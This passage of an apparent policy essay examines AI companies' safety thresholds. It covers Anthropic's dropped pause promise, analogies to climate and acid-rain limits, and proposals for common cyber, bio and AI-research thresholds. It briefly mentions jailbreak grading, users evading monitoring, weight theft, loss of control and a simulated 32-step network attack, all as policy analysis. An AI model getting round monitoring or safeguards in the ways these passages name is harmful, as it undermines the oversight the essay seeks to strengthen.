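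Anthropic probably did not have investors in mind when it wrote the policy. Investors need to know about threats to the business, and a company can face legal claims if it misleads them. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so officials and researchers who followed only those pages would have missed the disclosure.

### The promise to pause

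In version 2.2, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This commitment implies a promise to pause if the safeguards are not ready. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, also read the earlier policy as a promise to pause.

A footnote in the earlier policy allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. Anthropic could do this because it would then be adding little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside commentary on the policy's October 2024 version, quoted from the footnote.

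Version 3.0 removed the general promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It said that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it by pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

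The argument about competitors is serious, but the footnote only partly supports Karnofsky. The footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its requirements once a rival was creating a serious danger. In its current policy, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore replaced its promise in advance, without using the exception, because it thought it would probably need the exception later.

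Anthropic's description of the old promise also sounds more like the outsiders' reading than Karnofsky's. The company says it had committed to making its models' risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That sentence does not mention the promise's footnote about competitors.

This was hidden disagreement for people who took the headline commitment literally and did not know that Anthropic considered it conditional. They would have had grounds to object, particularly if the commitment had led them to join the company or argue against stricter laws. It was not hidden from specialists who had read the footnote. Whether it was hidden from Anthropic depends on when its leaders noticed the impression that Karnofsky described. If they noticed early and let it stand, Eisenberg's strategic ambiguity is the better description, but the public documents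 do not show whether they did.

### What it costs to declare a threshold crossed

A company may demand more proof before admitting that its model has crossed a threshold if the consequences of crossing are heavier. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company thinks there is a 40% chance that its new model has crossed one. If crossing means adding filters that cost $20 million, the company will probably switch them on and release the model. If crossing means a six-month halt that costs $10 billion, the company will see the same 40% as a reason to run more tests, and perhaps to question the threshold's wording. A strict promise can therefore lead a company to read the evidence leniently without anyone lying.

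Mowshowitz predicted roughly this. He expects a company to change a threshold, or find some other way to ignore the crossing, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. He would rather they honoured a threshold even when they thought a crossing "should not count".

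Anthropic's record fits the prediction reasonably well. It treated Opus 4 as over the threshold for known weapons when it had safeguards ready. It dropped the lower research threshold two weeks after admitting it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached it, and it rewrote the novel-weapons threshold after conceding that a literal reading covered existing models. It declared the upper research threshold met only after removing the general promise to pause. A halt at that point would have been extremely expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's first prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed.

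The order of events doesn't prove why Anthropic changed its thresholds. It may have learned from experience that they were in the wrong place, as it says. Crossing the novel-weapons threshold under the current policy would require only wider protections and some work with policymakers, not a halt, so a wish to avoid the consequences is a weaker explanation for that rewrite. The November declaration could reflect stronger evidence, or lawyers' advice about what Anthropic had to tell investors. No model crossed a threshold while the promise to pause was in force and the safeguards were missing, so Anthropic never had to choose between keeping the promise and finding a reason why it did not apply.

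If demanding requirements do discourage companies from honestly declaring a threshold met, weakening those requirements also has a drawback, because a declaration then changes less. Anthropic could declare the research threshold met in November partly because doing so required so little of it immediately. Alternatively, someone with no release to delay could make the judgement. METR came close to doing this when it published its doubts about the July models five days before the declaration. But METR depended on Anthropic for access, Anthropic controlled what METR could reveal, and Anthropic still decided whether a threshold had been met.

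## What have loosely defined limits done in climate and pollution policy?

Scientists and governments shared loosely defined numbers for decades before any AI company published a threshold, and researchers have been able to study how those numbers were used. Most of them look exact. People have meant several things by two degrees of warming, even though it sounds far more precise than "meaningful" help with a weapon.

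### One range for climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney had two climate models to estimate it from. One gave 2°C and the other 4°C, and Charney allowed half a degree of error on either side, as Gavin (2006), in *Climate sensitivity*, recounts:

2 − 0.5 = 1.5°C, and 4 + 0.5 = 4.5°C

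In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarises climate science for governments, still estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually cause 1.5–4.5°C of warming, although it had briefly raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007.

In 1998, Jeroen van der Sluijs and three colleagues called the estimated range for climate sensitivity an "anchoring device", because scientists had kept the same numbers since 1979 and adjusted what they meant as the science changed dramatically. According to Lahn's *Boundary Objects*, modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models, by doubling the carbon dioxide in each and seeing how far the temperature rose. Policymakers used it as a summary of how much warming to expect, and it was among the main points that the IPCC's chair presented to the first UN climate conference in 1995. Policymakers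 also influenced the research, because they wanted scientists to determine the Earth's actual sensitivity.

By 2013, the IPCC gave the range a probability of at least 66%, whereas Charney had given it none. Anyone who compared only the endpoints would have missed this change. An agreed range can also hide dissent. Van der Sluijs (2010) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus left too little room for scientific and political disagreement, and had held back political debate about climate in the Netherlands.

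The range finally narrowed in 2020, when a team led by the climate scientist Steven Sherwood calculated how likely the combined evidence would be under each possible value. It estimated a likely range of 2.6–3.9°C, less than half as wide as the old one, and in 2021 the IPCC adopted 2.5–4°C. Scientists and officials kept using the concept, so they evidently hadn't needed the wide range to share it.

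Two governments could agree on how likely each value of climate sensitivity is and still prepare for very different amounts of warming. *Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity* (Romero-Wilcock and Wieners, 2026) simulates policymakers who plan for the average expected sensitivity and others who plan for a worst case, the 99th percentile.

Lahn describes a similar split over global warming potentials, which convert other greenhouse gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The result depends on the period chosen. Methane breaks down fairly quickly, so it counts for about three times as much over 20 years as over 100. In 1990 the IPCC offered figures for three periods as "candidates for discussion". Policymakers soon treated the metric as a settled fact and used it to calculate national emissions and trade carbon credits.

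### Two degrees of what?

The 2°C limit on global warming is a target that grew partly out of research on climate sensitivity, an estimate of how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* traces the idea of a temperature limit to the economist William Nordhaus in the 1970s. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) traces it to rules of thumb that scientists and economists developed from that decade on. According to *Science as a "fixed point"?* (Lahn and Sundqvist, 2016), some early models suggested that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 2°C of warming. Analysts then used that figure as a convenient scenario for weighing costs and benefits, and researchers later studied it as a possible threshold of danger.

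In 1992, governments promised to avoid "dangerous" interference with the climate without deciding how much warming was dangerous, so they needed a temperature limit. The EU proposed 2°C in 1996, and the UN climate talks formally adopted it in 2010.

People can accept the 2°C limit for quite different reasons. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) distinguishes three. The limit may be the point where catastrophe starts, the best balance between the costs and benefits of climate policy, or a focal point, which is a choice people settle on because they expect everyone else to. 2.1°C is far worse than 1.9°C on the first view, but may be only slightly worse on the third, where the number is valuable mainly because everyone uses it.

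The 2°C limit also leaves out technical details. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, found that scientists variously measured the rise from 1750, from 1850 or from the average of 1980 to 1990. The world had already warmed by about 0.6°C before 1980 to 1990, so a 2°C rise from then would be about 2.6°C from pre-industrial times. The limit could apply to the temperature in 2100 or to the higher temperature the Earth would eventually reach. Scientific papers specified these details, but negotiators tended to omit them.

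The vagueness of the 2°C limit helped governments to agree on it. Before the Copenhagen conference in 2009, the EU wanted linked targets that included a maximum concentration of greenhouse gases, a date for emissions to peak and a division of the cuts between rich and poor countries. Governments could agree only on 2°C, which Cointe and colleagues call "the vaguest and the least directly binding" of the options. The United States, China and India could accept it without committing themselves to any particular cut.

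Researchers disagree about what the agreement was worth. *Governing by targets* concludes that 2°C became "largely symbolic" once the UN had endorsed it, because it was not tied to binding cuts. Cointe and colleagues are more hopeful, because scientists could now check governments' promises against a limit the governments had accepted. In 2010 the UN's environment programme did so, and found that emissions in 2020 would be at least five billion tonnes too high. Both assessments can be right, because scientists can use a limit to judge promises even if no government is obliged to meet it.

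Small island states and Bolivia openly objected that 2°C was too high. The island states wanted 1.5°C and Bolivia wanted 1°C. The 2015 Paris Agreement included 1.5°C as a more ambitious goal alongside 2°C, and the UN asked the IPCC for a report on it. Livingston and Rummukainen, in *Taking science by surprise*, argue that 1.5°C then became a boundary object too.

It was also unclear who had chosen the 2°C limit. In Copenhagen, governments attributed it to "the scientific view", but the IPCC has never endorsed a temperature limit, and scientists usually regard 2°C as a political choice.

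One detail missing from the 2°C limit is how likely the world should be to stay within it. That likelihood affects the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while staying within the limit. In 2021 the IPCC estimated the budget, counting from 2020, at 1,350 billion tonnes for an even chance of success and 1,150 billion for a two-in-three chance, a difference of about five years of global emissions. When Cointe and colleagues wrote in 2011, the political scientist Oliver Geden considered carbon budgets too rigid to be practical, partly because each new IPCC report would probably change them.

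### The Bali Box

Neither a temperature limit nor a global budget determines which countries must cut their emissions. The IPCC's 2007 report addressed this in a table on page 776, which negotiators called the Bali Box after the conference where it became prominent. In the scenario that people considered compatible with 2°C, rich countries would cut their emissions to 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020. For developing countries, the table gave only the phrase "substantial deviation from baseline", meaning emissions well below what they would otherwise have reached.

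Lahn and Sundqvist recount that the EU and the developing countries both wanted the 25–40% figure in the Bali decision, but for different reasons. The EU had promised to cut emissions by 20%, or by 30% if others made comparable efforts, and wanted to put pressure on the United States. The developing countries wanted the deepest possible cuts from every rich country. The United States objected, and the conference settled for mentioning the table in a footnote.

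In 2008 Michel den Elzen and Niklas Höhne, the scientists who had produced the table, published a number for the developing countries as well: 15–30% below baseline. They presented it as something the table had already implied. Some invented figures show why. Suppose the world can emit 90 units in 2020, and rich countries cut their emissions from 50 units to 35. That leaves 55 for everyone else. If the other countries would otherwise have emitted 70, they have to come in about a fifth lower:

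(70 − 55) ÷ 70 ≈ 21%

The EU adopted the new range as its negotiating position. At a briefing in March 2009, delegates from India, Bolivia and other developing countries challenged it and also began to question the 25–40% that their own side had been relying on. Den Elzen and Höhne had averaged the results of studies based on different, sometimes incompatible, principles of fairness, and had left out some proposals as politically unrealistic. The IPCC included no such table in its next report.

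This was hidden disagreement, or very close to it. The table had always required something of developing countries, but its precise half had drawn attention away from its vague half. Those countries had supported the table without knowing how much it required of them, and they objected when they found out.

Lahn and Sundqvist still think that numbers can work as boundary objects. They blame the failure partly on the pretence that the figures were pure science, and partly on the process, in which two European researchers tried to settle a question that governments had fought over for decades. They suggest that a more inclusive process might have produced numbers that more countries accepted. That may be true, but under any process the arithmetic would have left a remainder for somebody to accept.

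The 25–40% range for emissions cuts remained influential after it had lost credibility in the climate negotiations. In 2015 a court in The Hague regarded it as the norm that climate science required, and ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions by at least 25% by 2020 instead of the planned 17%.

### Critical loads and acid rain

Air pollution is a more successful case. *The critical load concept for emission abatement strategies in Europe* (2002) defines a critical load roughly as the amount of pollution that a lake, forest or other ecosystem can receive without harm. In 1979, after Scandinavian scientists had linked acid rain to sulphur from other countries, European and North American governments signed a treaty on cross-border air pollution. The countries that signed the first sulphur agreement, in 1985, promised to cut emissions by a flat 30%, regardless of where their sulphur landed.

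Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019), in *Acid rain and air pollution*, describe the method that replaced the flat cut. From 1988, each country had to map how much pollution its ecosystems could tolerate. Modellers then compared the maps with the pollution that was falling:

excess = pollution deposited − critical load

A computer model searched for the cheapest combination of emission cuts across Europe that would reduce the excess pollution by a given amount. Governments used the results to negotiate national limits on sulphur in 1994 and on several pollutants in 1999.

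Specialists needed a more precise definition of harm for each ecosystem. For lakes, they measured the water's capacity to neutralise acid, which indicates whether fish are at risk. For forests, they used the ratio of aluminium to calcium in soil water, because aluminium can poison tree roots. Negotiators could discuss critical loads without knowing either measure, an example of the movement between common and local versions that Star described.

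The specialists didn't have to agree on everything. A 1995 survey found that between 18% and 25% of Swedish lakes were acidified, depending on the assumptions (Munthe, Grennfelt and colleagues, 2002, *New concepts and methods for effect-based strategies on transboundary air pollution*). The traditional calculations also had no timescale, so they couldn't show whether an ecosystem would respond within a year or a thousand years.

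In a study that Munthe and colleagues also summarise, the sociologist Göran Sundqvist and two colleagues examined how people involved in the treaty talked about critical loads. Some described them as objective science. Some saw a policy tool, and thought the treaty had succeeded because policymakers steered the science where they wanted. Others saw hardly any boundary between the science and the policy. All three groups considered critical loads useful. The thesis *What Can Nature Withstand?* finds a further division, between those who started from environmental damage, those who started from available technology and those who started from cost.

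European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by at least 80% since their peak, but critical loads account for only part of the decline. West Germany and some of its neighbours acted before governments adopted the method, and emissions in Eastern Europe fell substantially only when communist-era industry collapsed around 1990. The United States achieved a similar reduction by letting power companies trade emission permits. The main accounts also come from insiders, since Grennfelt helped develop the concept and Sundqvist worked in a research programme that supported the negotiations. A safer claim is that critical loads helped governments agree on cuts that differed from country to country.

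### When looseness helped

The history of the word "resilience" shows the risk of sharing a term that nobody has to calculate. In ecology, it originally meant roughly how much disturbance an ecosystem can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. In 2007 Fridolin Brand and Kurt Jax reviewed the word's spread and listed ten definitions, some purely descriptive and others that treated resilience as desirable. They accepted that the vague word helped different fields talk to each other, but warned that it could obscure conflicts and become too unclear for research. For example, two people may agree that a coastal town should be resilient, though one wants a sea wall and the other wants to move the houses inland. Brand and Jax wanted ecologists to keep a precise definition to counter the vagueness.

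Critical loads had that counterweight, because every country had to submit a map and the model turned the maps into proposed limits. A government could see what the shared idea would require of it before signing anything. Developing countries backed the Bali Box before they saw a number for what it would require of them, and people who endorse resilience may never see such a number.

It was also safer for governments to be vague about the reasons for a limit than about the duties it imposed. They could disagree for years about whether 2°C was a point where danger rose sharply or just a convenient round number, because both views supported the same target. It was riskier to put off deciding who had to cut emissions. When governments did so in Copenhagen, they reached an agreement, but it required little of anyone. Climate sensitivity could stay loosely defined for longest, probably because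 it imposed no duties.

### How AI thresholds differ

| Limit | Who sets it | How long it has lasted | Who measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C of warming | Governments together | Since 1996 in the EU and 2010 at the UN | Climate scientists |
| Critical loads | Each country maps its own by a common method, and governments negotiate the cuts | In official use since 1988 | Each country, with shared monitoring and models |
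| OpenAI's High and Critical | OpenAI | Since April 2025 | OpenAI, with some outside testers |
| Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold | Anthropic | Reworded in May 2026 | Anthropic, with some outside testers |

Critical loads had twelve years to develop before governments signed the first agreement based on them in 1994. Experts first discussed them in 1982, and many scientists were sceptical until a series of workshops persuaded them. Frontier safety policies are only three years old, and companies keep rewriting them. AI models also change much faster than a lake's tolerance for acid does, so a company may release a stronger model before an argument about the last one is over.

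Researchers could also compare claims about acid rain with damage that had already happened. A Norwegian programme in the 1970s confirmed that acid rain was killing fish but found no significant evidence that it harmed Norway's forests. AI companies have hardly any past catastrophes to check their thresholds against.

Like AI companies, countries in the air-pollution treaty measure themselves. They report their own emissions and map their own critical loads, which gives them an obvious temptation to exaggerate what their soils can tolerate. But they work from common manuals, a central body compares their air measurements, and other governments can re-check the model's calculations. Monitoring stations in neighbouring countries could also expose a country that under-reported its sulphur emissions, whereas an AI company's rivals have no equivalent way to check its reports. Still, Grennfelt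 and colleagues complain that the treaty's programmes for monitoring ecosystems lack stable funding and the means to standardise their methods.

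## Would common, measurable thresholds work better?

AI companies have no common manual like those that countries use to map critical loads. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a method for setting common thresholds. Every company would use the same minimum threshold in each field and the same procedure for measuring whether a model has reached it, but could set a stricter threshold of its own.

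Advocates of common thresholds mainly argue that a shared minimum would reduce the competitive pressure on companies to weaken their thresholds. While thresholds are hard to compare, a company can adopt a weak one, release its models quickly and claim to have kept much the same promises as its rivals, who then come under pressure to weaken theirs. With a common minimum, outsiders could see which companies fell short.

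### Counting expected harm

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the method starts from expected harm, the average harm per year across all the ways events might turn out:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The calculation compares the harm from each type of attack with and without the AI model, and the differences add up to the harm the model causes. A model can increase any of the three quantities by leading more criminals to try, helping more of them succeed or making each success more harmful.

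Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year on small firms, that 2% succeed and that each success costs $5 million. A company then releases a model that anyone can use, and this raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%:

without the model: 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million = $100 million

with the model: 1,500 × 0.04 × $5 million = $300 million

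The model adds $200 million of expected harm a year. The harm depends on who can use the model, so Anterola and colleagues multiply that figure by an exposure factor. They set the factor at 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers, and lower if only vetted customers have access. It can be higher than 1 if the company publishes the model's weights, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. The table continues the example with invented factors and an invented limit of $100 million.

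| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | 3 | $600 million | Yes |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | 1 | $200 million | Yes |
| Vetted customers | 0.1 | $20 million | No |
| The company's own staff | 0.01 | $2 million | No |

The model has the same abilities in every row, so a threshold that describes an ability, like OpenAI's High, would give the same result each time. A threshold based on outcomes, like Google's, could give one result for a public release and another for a release to vetted customers. Both results are useful. A company can use the ability threshold as a warning before it has decided how to release a model, and under the outcome threshold, restricting access counts in the company's favor. But the outcome result is only as reliable as the exposure factor, and a theft of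 the weights could suddenly move a model from the bottom row to the top one.

### A test for cyberattacks

To apply the formula to real cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues took an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided the total among ten types of attack and estimated what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. The answer was $67.9 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what a public release would bring:

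$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

They present these figures as an illustration, and chose the exposure factors and most of the other inputs themselves. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and simple malware, and the model includes no benefit to defenders from AI. That is too pessimistic, but about $18 billion of added harm would remain even if AI-assisted defence cancelled out all of the increase from those common crimes.

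The $1 billion benchmark, taken from California's SB 53, is a weaker point because it refers to the damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. A million thefts of $1,000 each also cost $1 billion, but none of them is a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the benchmark only as a rough guide to scale.

The threshold they propose is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on any of these sums. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested successive models on this attack. A model reaches the lowest level when it completes the whole attack at least some of the time. Higher levels cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended targets, both unaided. The first models to complete all 32 steps were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026. GPT-5.5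 succeeded in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later test.

Those two models provide the best practical argument for a common threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack, but Anthropic's voluntary policy had no cyber threshold. Under the proposed minimum, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards at the same time.

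Models get further on such a test when they have more computing power, and the institute's researchers saw no sign of this levelling off, so the proposal fixes a budget of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes). A model that fails within that budget might succeed for an attacker who uses more.

The rule for counting successes also fails to do what Anterola and colleagues intended, which was to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter. A model reaches the level only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet that condition. A model that completes the attack one time in twenty would reach the level in about 40% of ten-run tests (1 − 0.95^10). Requiring a lower end of, say, 5% would fix this, but then someone would have to defend the choice of 5%.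 Anterola and colleagues hoped to avoid that by asking only whether the rate was zero.

The lowest level is also quickly becoming outdated. By December 2026, the institute had reported that OpenAI's two strongest released models broke into a much harder network in every completed run. A level that every leading model has passed can still establish that a company must have some safeguards, but only the higher levels can now distinguish between leading models.

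### Why biology produced no number

The same method gave no usable threshold for biological weapons, mainly because nobody can observe any of the three quantities in the formula. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has measured the chance of completing one, and the harm is hypothetical. If researchers misjudge cybercrime, they can use the next year's breaches to help correct their estimates, but no such record exists for biology. The companies' wording was less of an obstacle, since at the lower level all three companies describe similar people getting similar help.

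Anterola and colleagues break an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. An attacker has to get through all of them, so the chances multiply. With three stages and invented numbers, someone who has a 50% chance of planning an attack properly, a 2% chance of producing the agent and a 10% chance of spreading it would succeed one time in a thousand:

0.50 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.001

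A model that gave perfect planning advice would raise the first chance to 100%, and the attacker would succeed one time in 500. If a model instead raised the chance of production from 2% to 20%, the attacker would succeed one time in 100. Doubling the chance at any stage doubles the overall chance of success, but an easy stage has little room for improvement. The largest possible gains are therefore at the hard stages, which mostly involve materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

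Existing tests concentrate on the stages that depend on information, and none measures delivery directly. According to Anterola and colleagues, a suitable test would cover the whole attack, be too hard for today's models to get top marks on, and have support from several organisations. They found no test that met all three conditions. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering the whole attack, but other groups can't repeat them. In 2024 the research organisation RAND compared attack plans that people wrote with and without an AI model, and found no significant difference. Each plan was judged as a whole, so the results can't show which stage a model makes easier.

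It isn't safe to assume that the hard stages will stay hard. An attacker may have several ways of getting past a stage, and two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a combined chance of 19%:

1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.19

Laboratory automation and software for designing biological molecules could also turn some practical obstacles into problems that a computer can solve.

The proposal describes what a biological threshold should look like once the evidence exists, rather than setting a number now. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack and how unsure they are. A computer would then run many simulations with values drawn from those estimates. A model might cross the threshold if it at least doubled the chance of a successful attack in a tenth of the simulations, provided that most of the improvement came from the hard stages. This rule is quite cautious,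 since the other nine-tenths could show less improvement. Nobody has yet published such estimates for biology, but a group of organisations led by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, is working on the problem for the EU.

### Five times faster

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of progress instead of expected harm. They use an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. A company crosses the threshold if, over at least three months, its models' scores rise at least five times as fast as they used to.

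They tried the calculation on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. It scored 161, which was 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. Earlier Claude models had taken 357 days to gain 16 points:

357 ÷ 134 ≈ 2.7

Progress was therefore 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five.

The figure of five comes from OpenAI's Critical level, which requires that pace for "several months". Anthropic's threshold is a doubling over a year. Anterola and colleagues show that the two can involve the same amount of extra progress if "several" means three:

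Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 extra months of progress

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 extra months of progress

They chose OpenAI's version as the common minimum because it is less demanding on companies, so all three should be able to accept it. The two rules require the same amount of extra progress, but they aren't equivalent. A company whose pace of progress tripled for a year would gain 24 extra months of progress, twice what either rule requires, without ever reaching the fivefold pace that OpenAI's version also requires. Anthropic declared its own threshold met in November on the basis of a doubling, which would not have met the common minimum.

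The test has other weaknesses, most of which its designers point out. It detects acceleration only after the fact, since the AI that produced a fast improvement was at work before the improved model existed. A company could slow the measured pace by delaying a release. The test also doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that very fast progress is worrying whatever the cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. But outsiders could calculate the pace themselves from published scores and dates, without the confidential forecasts on which Anthropic's declaration partly rested.

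### The case for a limit on harm

A measurable test still leaves open how much danger is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold sets that level directly, and they give several reasons to have one. It can make a company's conduct better reflect society's concerns, since the company would otherwise tend to weigh only its own losses. It helps the company spend its safety budget consistently, because a common unit lets it compare how much harm another million dollars would prevent in biology and in cybersecurity. It also obliges the company to act on its risk estimates, because if it sets the limit before seeing an estimate, it can't decide afterwards that the estimated risk is tolerable.

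Koessler and colleagues give equally serious reasons against risk thresholds. Estimating the risk is extremely hard, and a company with a limit to meet has an incentive to produce low estimates. AI is also a general-purpose technology with large benefits, so a limit based only on harm could block a model that would prevent more deaths than it caused. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much a company should spend to reduce a risk, and how to treat uncertainty about all of this. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not be the sole basis for a strict rule, at least until the estimates improve. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the thresholds.

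In 2025, Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made a related proposal for thresholds of "intolerable" risk, a term used in the Seoul commitments. They recommended a margin of safety, so that a company acts well before a model reaches the intolerable level. If a tenfold increase in the chance of an attack would be intolerable, the company might have to act at a threefold increase. They also wanted people outside the companies to help set the thresholds, and preferred setting adequate thresholds soon to waiting for perfect ones. A margin is a sensible response to poor measurement, but people would still have to agree that a tenfold increase was intolerable.

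### Is a precise number worse than a vague word?

A precise number can create false confidence. People quoted the 2°C limit for years without asking what it was measured from, and they could repeat "$67.9 billion" just as carelessly. But a number with published assumptions is easier to challenge than the word "meaningful", and some conclusions hold even when the estimates behind them are far off. The added harm from a public release would be about $14 billion if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, and about $136 billion if it costs $1 trillion. Both figures are far above $1 billion. For a release to vetted customers, Anterola and colleagues found that the conclusion depended on the inputs, and they made no strong claim.

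The lack of past disasters may not rule out estimates either. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests the same exercise for the worst AI risks. People could compare and criticise the resulting estimates, but the exercise wouldn't make them accurate. Two insurers can price the same hypothetical attack very differently, and they can't find out whose estimate was closer unless an attack happens.

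Companies may also lower their estimates to stay under the limit. The formula makes this easy because it multiplies the estimates together. A company that halved its estimates of attempts, success and harm, with a plausible excuse for each, would cut the result to an eighth, from $800 million to $100 million. The best protection is to have outsiders set the inputs before anyone tests the model. Vague thresholds leave the temptation in place, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's disputes showed, and make manipulation harder to catch. An auditor can question an estimate of 1,500 attacks but has little to check in a judgement that help was not "significant".

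A third objection is that rules written now could lock in today's poor understanding. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds instead help to avoid locking in safeguards too early, because a company can change its safeguards as long as it keeps the risk below the limit. This argument works well for a limit on harm but less well for a particular test. The 32-step attack went from impossible to routine for the leading models within a year. A law that named it would have needed amending almost immediately, so any common test needs someone responsible for replacing it.

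Finally, a number leaves out whatever people can't count or didn't think to include. The $500 billion estimate excludes stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Expected harm also treats a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths as equal to the certainty of 1,000 deaths:

0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000

Many people would think the two call for very different precautions. Regulators can partly address this by setting several limits, with a much lower permitted probability for the largest disasters. They can also protect particular groups. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Harms without an obvious unit are harder to include. Nobody has a good way to express the loss of human control over AI in dollars, and deaths would also be a poor measure of some versions of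 it.

The objections apply more to deciding everything with one number than to measuring. They are strongest in biology, where a precise threshold would rest on guesses, and weakest for the cyber test, where a model either gets through the network or doesn't.

### Who would set the level?

Companies could set common thresholds together, since they know their models best and can move faster than a legislature. The Frontier Model Forum has begun with a narrower project, a shared scale for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale would grade each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, much as security specialists already grade software flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports "harmonized frameworks" for transparency, stronger public testing and rules that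 governments tighten as they learn.

The main objection is that companies would be setting their own limits. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), all three leading developers have weakened their safety promises or found ways round them in the past two years, and no outside rule prevented it. A promise that three companies made together might be harder to drop than one made alone, but they could still drop it together if all three found it inconvenient at the same time.

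People who want outside checks without waiting for official standards favour independent auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could take the measurements that the harmonised cyber threshold needs. They could run the simulated attack. They could also check how often a company approves a false identity, how often users get round its monitoring and how well it protects the model's weights, all of which affect the exposure factor. But somebody else has to set the limit, by deciding whether $20 million or $200 million of added harm is too much.

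In September 2026, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked the Senate to give that decision to the government. Their letter called for binding standards set by officials rather than companies, and for mandatory independent audits. Several politicians have since offered plans. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles that Senator Maria Cantwell set out in October for dealing with catastrophic and other AI risks.

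*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is the plan closest to a common threshold. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, unveiled it on 17 November, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Kelly complains that AI has "no common measuring stick" and that a handful of developers write their own. Under his plan, the national standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would draw up a common hazard scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and check the safeguards during development.

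Kelly models the scale on two existing ones. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure. Biosafety levels for laboratories depend more on expert judgement about how infectious and deadly a microbe is and whether a treatment exists. An AI model has no comparable quantity to measure, so an AI hazard scale would probably look more like the biosafety levels, with experts placing each model in a category.

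The plan doesn't specify what would put a model at any level. Kelly wants the agencies to test the levels against real incidents. That could work for cyberattacks and perhaps for loss of control, since the break-in at Hugging Face was a case of both. It wouldn't work for biological weapons. Government experts would have access to classified weapons research, which Anterola and colleagues didn't have, but like them they would lack real attacks to test against.

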